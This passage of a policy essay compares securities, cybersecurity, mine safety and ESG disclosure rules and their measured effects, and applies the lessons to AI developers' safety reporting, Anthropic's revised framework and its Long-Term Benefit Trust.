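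The SEC did something similar in 2021, when it barred dealers from publicly quoting over-the-counter shares unless the company kept its information current. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg followed more than 3,000 securities without current disclosures. The companies behind about 800 of them began disclosing in time. The prices of those securities rose by 19.5% relative to the market in the three days around the first sign that the companies would comply, and even shares of companies with no revenue gained. Among securities that lost their public quotes, the proportion with both a buying and a selling price fell from roughly 90% to under 15%.

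The 19.5% figure overstates the value of the information, because companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did also kept a public quote that the others lost. If a company with nothing good to report gains as much as the rest, investors are probably paying for the quote rather than the information.

Frontier developers would be unlikely to drop out over cost, as the small companies did, because a governance report costs almost nothing compared with a training run. But they might avoid a rule in other ways. A rule that applied only to listed companies, for example, would give developers another reason to stay private.

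These studies also measure gains to investors, and a share price can rise after a disclosure rule even if the rule makes no one outside the company safer. Leuz and Wysocki found little evidence on how disclosure rules affect whole markets, or on whether they change how companies behave.

Research on the internal control reports does examine what happens inside companies. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with section 404, so Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies above and below that threshold. The reports led companies to state their earnings more cautiously, but on balance they reduced the market value of small companies. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that did not need an auditor's opinion. These companies saved nearly $390 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but some wrongly reported that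 their controls were effective. The researchers estimated that leaving the faults in those controls unrepaired lowered earnings by about $720 million.

That comparison is useful for AI because every company in it had to report on its controls, but outsiders checked only some of the reports. Some managers whose reports were not checked missed faults or hid them.

### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011 and 2018, then adopted a binding rule (SEC, 2023). Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires every company to describe each year how it manages material cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees them, and what role and expertise its managers have. Because Item 106 requires a description of a company's "processes, if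 any", a company that has none can comply by saying so.

Opponents of the rule raised objections that AI developers could repeat almost word for word. Business groups warned that detailed filings would show attackers how a company defends itself. Other opponents expected companies to organise their security around the rule's headings instead of their own needs.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed 3,440 Item 106 disclosures from the first year. They sorted sentences about cybersecurity by subject and compared the new section with the older risk factors section in the same year's reports.

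| Subject | Share of cybersecurity sentences in risk factors | Share in the new section |
|---|---|---|
| Material risks | 76% | 13% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16% | 43% |
| Board oversight | 1% | 20% |
| Management's role | 1% | 13% |

Companies had written almost nothing about governance until a disclosure item required it. The typical company then kept the 26 sentences in its risk factors and added 29 new ones, rather than just moving old text.

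The new sentences were often vague. To measure boilerplate, Haapamäki and Sihvonen had a language model summarise each disclosure. The summaries were on average 59% shorter than the originals, compared with 79% in earlier research on the section where managers discuss their results. Any summary loses some information, so not all of the text removed was worthless. They also counted concrete details such as names, dates and numbers, and found about one for every twenty words.

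More worrying, companies that had suffered an attack or had known weaknesses in their computer systems did not write longer or more specific disclosures than other companies. Companies facing more litigation risk wrote shorter, less detailed ones, and companies tended to imitate their peers. In *Reporting Cybersecurity Under New Rules A Template Using Generative AI*, the law firm Mayer Brown had an AI system produce a model disclosure from a large sample of filings, which suggests that the filings were very similar.

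Nothing in AT&T's first disclosure would have helped a reader tell the company from a better-defended one. AT&T reported that its board had delegated oversight to the audit committee and that its security office had "a large team of highly trained security professionals across multiple countries". A reader could check the committee's role, but "large" and "highly trained" are too vague to disprove. Two months later, intruders copied records of AT&T customers' calls and texts.

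Investors seem to have learned little from the disclosures. In a sample of 1,204 filings, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no link between the disclosures' length, padding or specificity and movements in share price or trading volume. Analysts did not ask significantly more about cybersecurity on earnings calls. Industry experts interviewed for the study thought the rule's main value was in making companies document their governance internally. If that is right, share prices are a poor measure of its benefit, but it remains to be shown that better documents led to better security. The study also covers only the first year.

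Researchers disagreed about boilerplate long before this rule. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) reviews the earlier work. Some studies found that after the 2011 guidance, what companies disclosed about cyber risk was less closely linked to the attacks they later suffered, possibly because more companies had begun listing the same risks. Other studies found that longer disclosures were associated with more incidents, or that investors used the disclosures. Companies tended to disclose more after an attack, but one study found no evidence that the quality of their disclosures improved.

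The incident reports are weak in a different way, because anyone who counts only Item 1.05 filings will miss most of the incidents. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents from their text, and 48 of them used Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies reported about two thirds of incidents under other items, mostly a catch-all. Some of this was proper, because SEC staff had advised companies in 2024 to use the catch-all for incidents they had not judged material.

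The four-day deadline also starts only when the company decides that an incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but that still leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model has the same flaw.

### Where the analogy fails

Securities law protects investors, so a danger to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. Shareholders can't lose more than the $500 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million, or 0.1% of what they own. The expected damage is $2 billion. A reasonable investor might therefore ignore a risk that the public would very much want to know about.

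The gap is also wide for events that cost the company nothing. If a chief executive overrules the safety staff and no accident follows, the accounts look the same as if everyone had agreed. Investors might even prefer the earlier release. Congress has sometimes used SEC filings to publish facts of wider interest, as with mine safety. The filings could cover these events too, but only if a rule required companies to report them whether or not they were material to investors.

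A large listed company can also leave out of its disclosures safety problems that a smaller one might have to disclose. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, but also earns enormous sums from advertising. A lapse that would be material to a company that only builds models may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

Private companies must not defraud investors, but they do not have to file regular reports. Strauss and colleagues explain how this exemption grew. A company once had to register when it reached 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the income or wealth test for accredited investors. It also excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. A fund that pools money from many people can count as a single shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore raise billions of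 dollars without filing a 10-K, though Anthropic has since issued a prospectus.

### Proposals to add AI to the filings

Strauss and colleagues want to model AI disclosure on the cybersecurity rule. Companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and add a yearly section to the 10-K on who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors it, and which outside suppliers it depends on. To cover private developers, they would count the investors behind each pooled fund and require registration once a company had raised, for example, $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders.

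One paper bases its claim that companies say too little on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, and safety rarely came up. A language model classified about two thirds of the filings with readable text as positive in tone. That fits disclosure theory's prediction that companies selectively report good news, though many companies had no AI accident to report.

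They also write that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", because companies now report incidents faster and in a form that is easier to compare. The evidence on Item 106 is less encouraging. If companies had to describe their AI oversight in a yearly section, they would probably write many sentences like AT&T's.

The trigger Strauss and colleagues chose is a bigger problem for severe risks. A company would report when an AI system had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers or finances, such as an outage or a model that mispriced loans. They prefer this to technical thresholds because courts and investors already understand it. But a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon has no such effect until the company delays the model or somebody misuses it. Their proposed guidance comes closer by covering important changes to safety guardrails, but only where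 those changes were material.

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on investors' behalf, voted with some dissent to recommend a milder version. Companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report material internal and consumer-facing uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee's draft would have added these disclosures to existing items, including Item 106, instead of creating a new one.

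The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea at the same meeting, arguing that the agency's rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) said that the recommendation was unlikely to lead to new rules or guidance, but that companies could use it as a guide to good practice.

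Atkins has a point about the large risks, since the existing items on risk factors, lawsuits and business trends are broad enough to cover AI. But companies' answers have often lacked detail. According to Strauss and colleagues, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that companies including Netflix and Salesforce discussed AI risks only superficially, and SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies asking for more detail. The general items also don't require companies to say who oversees AI. Before Item 106, when companies answered general questions about cybersecurity, only about one sentence in a hundred dealt with board oversight.

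A dedicated AI disclosure item would therefore get companies to write about governance, and narrow questions with countable answers could limit the boilerplate. But if the item kept the materiality test, as both proposals do, a great deal would still go undisclosed. A developer could omit an overruled safety objection on the grounds that it did not matter to investors, and might be right under securities law.

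## What studies of ESG reporting found

Company reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters deal partly with harm to people who own no shares in the company, so they resemble AI safety disclosures more closely than financial accounts do. Companies first published ESG reports by choice, and many governments later made them compulsory, so researchers have been able to study both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Much of the research uses an older term, corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting, for roughly the same thing.

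### What companies report by choice

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou wrote in 2016 that nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan, France and the United Kingdom issued sustainability reports, as did the vast majority of the 100 largest in the United States. The theory of unraveling predicts something like this, since a large company without a report would look as if it had something to hide. But a company can publish a long report and still leave out its worst pollution.

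In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), the same three researchers measured how often this happens among 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of its environmental impacts that it disclosed, counting every impact equally, with the share it disclosed when each impact was weighted by the damage it does.

Suppose a company produces ten kinds of pollution that together cause $100 million of damage a year, and one of them causes $80 million of that. If the company reports only the other nine, it has disclosed 90% of the kinds of pollution but only 20% of the damage. The 70-percentage-point gap measures how selective the report is.

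Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, even though they had the most to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger global norms. The reason is probably that readers already know, for example, that a coal-burning power company emits carbon dioxide, and would notice if its report left that out.

Frontier AI developers also get plenty of scrutiny, but outsiders could not measure how selective a developer's report was. An analyst can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, and so can tell how much a report leaves out, but outsiders have no comparable way to estimate how many safety objections an AI developer's managers overruled.

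### What mandates did to reports and share prices

*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) compared companies under a reporting mandate with companies that did not yet have one. This was possible because countries introduced their mandates in different years. The mandates made reports more common and improved their quality, especially among companies with poor ESG performance, which gain most from silence when reporting is voluntary. Financial analysts' earnings forecasts also became more accurate and closer to one another.

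In the published version of their study, which covers 65 countries, Krueger and colleagues found that shares became easier to trade after ESG reporting became mandatory. The effect was strongest where a government body imposed the mandate and companies could not skip a disclosure by giving a reason, an option known as "comply or explain". Someone drafting an AI rule should be wary of that option, because a developer can nearly always cite security or trade secrets.

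The 2021 draft also found that negative ESG incidents became less likely after countries introduced ESG mandates. That result would matter far more for AI than easier trading does, but the published paper is mainly about trading. Countries that introduce ESG mandates may also be tightening other rules at the same time, which could explain the drop in incidents.

Grewal, Riedl and Serafeim studied how investors reacted as the European Union moved towards requiring large listed companies to report on non-financial matters. Shares in the affected companies fell slightly on average. Investors expected companies with strong ESG performance to gain an advantage over weak ones. They also expected the rule to be costly for companies that would have to reveal useful information to competitors or might become political targets.

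A fall in share prices does not show that a disclosure rule is a mistake. If a factory has been polluting a river for free and investors now expect it to have to stop, its shareholders lose money and the people downstream stand to gain. Researchers have to measure the pollution to find out whether those people did gain.

### The mine safety study

The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires every mine owner registered with the SEC to list its safety citations and injuries in its annual and quarterly reports. The owner must also file a Form 8-K whenever an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which keeps miners out of an area until the company has dealt with the hazard.

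Mine operators already had to report this information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, which published it on its website. The law only added a second place where the same facts appeared. The case is useful to researchers because any effect must come from where the facts appeared and who read them there.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered. Both groups had the same safety law and the same inspectors, and the safety agency published both groups' records on its website. Only the registered owners also had to include their records in financial reports. If the registered mines improved more than the others after 2010, the filings are a plausible cause.

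The registered owners' mines did improve more than the comparison mines. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 registered owners, whose mines received about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour than the comparison mines. Injuries fell by 13%. Citations were divided by inspection hours so that a mine wouldn't look safer simply because inspectors had spent less time there.

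Companies report their own injuries, so they might have hidden more of them once investors were reading the reports. But inspectors write the citations, so a company cannot lower that number by underreporting. Since injuries and citations fell by similar amounts, the mines probably did become safer.

The improvement came with a loss of productivity, which Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from the business school where three of the four researchers worked, puts at 0.9%. At a company with 1,000 miners, of whom 30 are injured in a typical year, the rule would prevent about four of those injuries and reduce output by the equivalent of nine workers.

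The researchers think that repeating public information in SEC filings had an effect because investors had not been looking at the agency's website, or had found its data hard to interpret. They call the filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on a Form 8-K, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that market themselves as socially responsible reacted particularly strongly. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse for citations that appeared both on the website and in a Form 8-K.

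An early draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost 0.39% of their value on average when they disclosed an imminent danger order. For a company worth $2 billion, that is about $8 million, which is enough for managers to notice.

The owner of Upper Big Branch was a listed company, and the boards of other listed companies may have tightened safety because they saw what happened to it, rather than because of the filings. This explanation is hard to rule out completely. The reactions of funds and share prices make it more likely that the filings mattered, but they do not show how much of the 13% the filings caused.

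Karen Woody, a legal scholar, made two objections to the law itself. She argued that it stretches the idea of materiality "to a breaking point", because Congress wanted to make mines safer and used investors only as a means. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing a separate statute instead of using securities law. She also objected that the law leaves out mines that are not owned by SEC-registered companies, and she is plainly right. The exempt mines gave researchers their comparison group, but the people who work in them got no benefit from the rule.

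The study weakens a common argument against disclosure rules for AI developers, that they already publish the facts on their websites. A fact in a standard filing can reach people who would never read a model's technical documentation. But disclosure has an effect only if some of those people care about the fact and have power over the company. Mutual funds could sell their shares in a mining company, and they knew that an imminent danger order could halt work and cost money. It is less clear that any investor would sell shares in an AI developer because its safety team had been overruled.

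### Emissions, pollution and spending

A British rule on greenhouse gases provides a similar test. From October 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. Large industrial sites such as power plants and steel mills already reported their emissions to a public European register, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

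*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared sites belonging to British listed companies, including sites elsewhere in Europe, with sites belonging to listed companies in other EU countries over the ten years around Britain's carbon disclosure rule. Emissions at the British companies' sites fell by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, and the companies' gross margins did not change significantly.

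More than two thirds of those British companies had already been giving emissions figures to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme with no binding reporting standards. So the mandate apparently led to cuts that voluntary reporting had not. Downar and colleagues suggest that publishing an emissions total in the annual report exposes a company to public embarrassment, which it can escape only by lowering the number.

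Any estimate of the rule's effect has to separate it from that of a British carbon tax on power generation, which also began in 2013. Companies may have moved emissions to sites outside Europe, which the register does not cover, though Downar and colleagues cite other research that found no such shift between countries. Companies with many sites, more foreign emissions and more lines of business cut emissions less, perhaps because it is harder to hold one manager responsible.

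*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and found that emissions fell by about 16%, twice the drop that Downar and colleagues found. It relied on figures that companies gave voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project and on estimates by private data firms, whereas Downar and colleagues used verified emissions for each site. The samples also differ, so the data sources may not explain the whole gap. Still, independently checked figures are better evidence of whether a disclosure rule works.

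In China, mandatory reporting reduced pollution but made companies less profitable. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang) studied a 2008 requirement that companies in two stock exchange indexes, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, report on their social responsibility. It compared how these companies changed between 2006 and 2011 with how companies outside the mandate changed. The companies that had to report became less profitable, even though the mandate did not require them to spend anything on social responsibility. Wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where these companies were concentrated.

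HKUST's *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019) attributes the result to regulators and campaign groups using the reports to pressure companies. If so, the effect depended on regulators who could act on what they read. The evidence on pollution is also less direct than in the mine study, because every local factory affects a city's air and water.

A later Chinese rule made some companies report what they did to reduce poverty, in addition to their general ESG reports. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that these companies spent much more on fighting poverty and also polluted more. The extra pollution came mostly from companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition. They seem to have paid for the poverty work, which people were watching, by neglecting pollution. Anyone choosing which facts AI developers must disclose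 should worry about a similar side effect.

If a rule required AI developers to publish how many people work on safety, they might hire more safety staff and give each of them less computing power for experiments.

The European Union's 2014 directive was much broader. It required large listed companies to publish yearly non-financial reports, starting with the 2017 financial year. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) compared affected European companies with American ones and found that the European companies increased their CSR activities, beginning before the directive took effect. Companies presumably wanted something good to report in the first year. A study of an AI disclosure rule would miss this kind of change if it covered only the period after the rule took effect.

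"CSR activities" is a much looser measure than injuries or tonnes of carbon dioxide, though. It relies on data that a commercial provider collects largely from what companies publish. If a company has long had a staff training policy but first mentions it because of the directive, it could appear to have adopted the policy that year. Researchers can try to separate reporting from activity, but they have no inspector's record to check their results against.

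### Why ratings disagree

Investors usually buy ratings from agencies that condense each company's ESG record into a score, rather than read hundreds of reports themselves. If the reports were informative, agencies rating the same company should give it similar scores.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared the scores of six leading ESG rating agencies and found that they often disagreed. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two agencies ranked companies identically and 0 that their scores had no linear relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. The ESG agencies agreed least on governance, where the average correlation was only 0.30.

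"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" attributes about 56% of the disagreement between rating agencies to their measuring the same thing in different ways. To judge how a company treats its workers, for instance, one agency might look at staff turnover and another at lawsuits. Another 38% of the disagreement came from covering different subjects, and only 6% from giving the subjects different weights. An agency's general opinion of a company also seemed to affect the scores it gave in individual categories.

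More disclosure doesn't necessarily help ESG rating agencies agree. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi (2022) found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, and that the disagreement grew after countries made ESG disclosure compulsory. For example, a manufacturer might report its injuries for the first time, with 40 this year and 30 the year before. One agency might rate the company well because 40 is below the industry average, while another marks it down because injuries rose. Without the figures, both would have had to make similar guesses.

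The same study found more disagreement about outcomes than about policies. There is still reason to want AI developers to report countable results. Agencies can agree that a company has a policy just by checking that the document exists, and the document may have no effect. Disagreement about a real number is more useful than agreement about an empty policy, since readers can at least argue about what the number should be compared with.

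A rule can settle part of that argument in advance. The mine safety figures had legal definitions, and researchers could divide them by hours of inspection. If AI developers must report overruled safety objections, the rule needs to define "objection" and "overruled". It also needs to require the number of objections that managers accepted, because rejecting three objections out of four is different from rejecting three out of sixty.

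### What assurance adds

Assurance is an independent reviewer's opinion that a report is accurate, and it has two levels. For limited assurance, the reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem wrong, then states that they found nothing to suggest the report is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, the reviewer tests the underlying records and systems and affirms that the report is fairly stated.

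Even the weaker checks seem to find mistakes. Brian Ballou and colleagues (2018) found that companies with assured CSR reports were more likely to restate figures from earlier years, which suggests that the reviewers were finding errors that would otherwise have gone uncorrected. But companies chose whether to pay for assurance, and those that did may have been more careful companies that would have corrected more errors anyway.

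The European directive of 2014 required auditors to check only that a company had produced a non-financial statement, and it let each country decide whether anyone should verify the contents. Its successor, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), requires limited assurance. The EU once planned to consider requiring reasonable assurance, but The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reported in November that the EU had removed that option. The European Commission is now consulting on how reviewers should carry out limited assurance.

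Assurance is also more useful for figures than for descriptions of governance. A reviewer can compare an emissions figure with fuel bills and meter readings. If a company writes that its board "regularly considers" climate risk, the reviewer can check the minutes for the subject but cannot easily judge the quality of the discussion. An AI developer could similarly get a clean opinion on a vague description of its safety committee, and the opinion would make the description look better than it is.

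### Where the mandates stand

By late 2026 several of the most ambitious ESG rules had been cut back or blocked.

| Rule | What it requires | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting directive (CSRD) | A yearly report on environmental, social and governance matters | The EU cut its scope in February 2026, and member states have until March 2027 to adopt the change |
| SEC climate rule | Material climate risks and board oversight of them, plus material emissions at larger companies | The SEC suspended it in April 2024, a month after adopting it, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025 |
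| California SB 253 | Yearly emissions, for companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state | The state set a first deadline of August 2026 |
| California SB 261 | A report on climate-related financial risk every two years, for companies with revenue above $500 million | An appeals court blocked enforcement in November 2025 while it considered a challenge |

The EU directive would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. According to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026), it now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported that the Commission also revised the reporting standards and, in July, adopted a voluntary standard for smaller companies.

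National governments are following. In October Sweden's government proposed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above five billion kronor. Colliander (2026) noted in *Färre bolag måste hållbarhetsrapportera* that this turnover limit is higher than an official inquiry had suggested and in line with what the main business lobby had asked for. The change could apply to accounts for the current year.

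Companies' objections to the cost of disclosure have merit. The SEC estimated that its climate rule would cost a company an average of roughly $200,000 to $740,000 a year over the first decade, depending on what the company had to report. That expense is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one, and a small company not covered by a rule may still have to answer questions from larger customers that are. The studies from China and the American mines also found that companies spent money on changing their conduct, in addition to the cost of reporting.

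Supporters can point to the British companies, whose margins held up while their emissions fell. They can also say that the rule is meant to impose some of the costs, since a mine that used to save money by risking its workers now has to spend it on safety. A standard report may save work if it replaces dozens of questionnaires from investors and customers.

The European Commission justified its cutback of reporting requirements partly as relief for small and medium-sized companies. *By invitation only*, a report by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the campaign group Transparency International EU, uses meeting records to argue that the Commission mostly consulted large companies and ones linked to American interests, often behind closed doors. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, had already found maladministration by the Commission. Meeting records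 show who had access, but not whether that access changed the law.

Cost is a weak objection to reporting by frontier AI developers, because their training runs cost far more than any report. A rule with a high threshold would exempt small firms, whose burdens helped bring down the European rule. But a few rich companies that all face the same rule can easily coordinate against it, and lawmakers will depend on them for technical advice.

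American developers may also have a First Amendment argument against disclosure requirements. Business groups say that California's climate laws unconstitutionally compel speech, and they could say the same of a law that required AI developers to describe their safety governance. American courts have generally been more willing to uphold laws that compel statements of plain fact than laws that compel opinions on disputed subjects.

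### What carries over to AI safety governance

Conduct improved most clearly after rules about things that could be counted, such as mine citations, which inspectors wrote, and emissions in the European register, which independent verifiers checked. There is much less evidence that describing a process improves it. The first filings under the cybersecurity rule were full of vague descriptions of board oversight, which suggests that companies can meet a requirement to describe their processes without doing anything differently.

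AI developers cannot simply report the outcome that matters most, severe accidents, because these are too rare to show whether a new rule works. American mines have thousands of injuries a year, so a fall of 13% shows up in the data. Suppose that five AI developers have a total of ten serious incidents a year. A 13% improvement would prevent about one, while chance would typically move the total by about three in either direction. It would take more than forty years of records before a new rule, and as many after it, to tell whether the rule had worked.

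Developers could also lower their incident counts by looking less hard for incidents. Mining companies could do the same with injuries, but not with citations, because government inspectors issue those. A citation records a breach of a safety rule, usually before anyone has been hurt, so citation counts measure how well a company runs its safety process.

This suggests that AI rules should require something between a description of the safety committee and a count of disasters. A rule could require developers to report how often someone outside the company found them breaking their own safety procedures, and the number of hours or tests behind that figure. David Rein's adversarial test of Anthropic's internal monitoring was similar to a mine inspection. But there is no agreed scale for grading the vulnerabilities that such a test finds, so readers could not compare developers' results.

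## What AI developers have disclosed by choice, and what Anthropic's share listing added

AI developers promised to publish safety information well before any law required it. Comparing those promises with what the companies published gives a rough test of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 allows a second test, because securities law made the company disclose facts about its governance that outsiders had requested for years.

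### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests they had run. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments did not require any company to explain who inside it approved a release.

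In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on how well their public record matched these commitments. The average score was about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Some of the eleven may protect their weights well without saying so publicly, since the researchers could credit only what companies had disclosed.

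At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish, by February 2025, safety frameworks that set out how much risk was too much. They agreed to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below that level, to assign responsibility for safety internally, and to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments. But a company could leave out anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company judged for itself when that exception applied.

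### What the frameworks contain

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, so low scores alone may not mean much. The researchers therefore calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% on governance. The median company got only 20% on governance, the widest gap in any part of the frameworks. On analysing and evaluating risk, even a company that matched the best would get only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do some of that analysis well.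 That doesn't explain the low governance scores, because a company that has not described who is responsible for risk can look at how a competitor did it.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

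That fits poorly with the theory of unraveling, which should apply better to the name of the person who approves releases than to almost any other fact about safety governance. OpenAI and Anthropic name that person, but apparently too few customers or investors care enough to penalise companies that don't.

Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing steps as serious as pausing development. An outsider could rarely show that a company had broken a promise to consider something.

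Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appeared in the framework, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A developer with an excellent audit team that it never mentions would get zero. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to how much a company discloses, but not to how safe it is.

Two broader scorecards also found large gaps. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics give each company a point for each of 100 facts it discloses, mostly about training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The academics had made the questions harder and changed which companies they covered, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. But IBM scored 95 on the harder version, which suggests that the others could have disclosed far more.

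The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, for its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Like ESG ratings, these grades depend partly on the raters' opinions. In the July 2025 edition, the institute reported that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. That finding is more useful than a grade because anyone can check it, and the other companies could have quickly fixed the problem by publishing their own policies.

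### Rewriting a promise

Companies can also take back their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments when revising their frameworks, without a clear justification. The best-known example came after their study.

In its first safety framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do, regardless of how other companies behaved. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and adopted the current arrangement, which separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

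Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also doubted that one company alone could achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep out a hostile state. It had hoped governments would turn similar commitments into law, but this had mostly not happened.

This argument has some merit, because a pause by the leading developer gains little time if a rival is two months behind. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and its promise was useful to outsiders only if it would still hold when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

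Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had raised a related concern about companies that measure their risk against their competitors'. If each developer may accept whatever risk the others accept, standards can fall across the industry without any company looking worse than the rest.

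The change seems lasting. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access but will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

Anthropic truthfully announced the change and published the new text, so a law against false statements would not have helped. Unraveling would not have helped either, because it applies to facts a company already knows, not to promises. A disclosure rule could make a company report that it had withdrawn a promise and explain why, but it could not make the company keep the promise.

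### The Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing

A company can rewrite a safety framework more easily than its charter, the legal document that sets out who holds which powers. Anthropic put one of its main safeguards in its charter. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the safeguard as an independent body of five trustees, whom Anthropic tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company's success. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect directors.

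This power is worth little if shareholders can easily remove it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described procedures that needed the trustees' consent and, as "a kind of failsafe", one that let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without that consent.

Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. Amazon and Google had invested heavily, and outsiders did not know how many votes they had. If investors who wanted faster growth held 70% of the votes, they could overrule the trust with a two-thirds threshold, but with an 85% threshold they would also need half of the remaining votes.

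Another compulsory disclosure, Anthropic's charter, provided part of the answer. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where companies must file their charters with the state and anyone can buy a copy. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an automatically generated reference site, an older version of the charter let holders of either 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all voting power overrule the trust. That is weak evidence for exact legal terms, but if the summary is right, outside investors would have struggled to overrule the trust without the founders.

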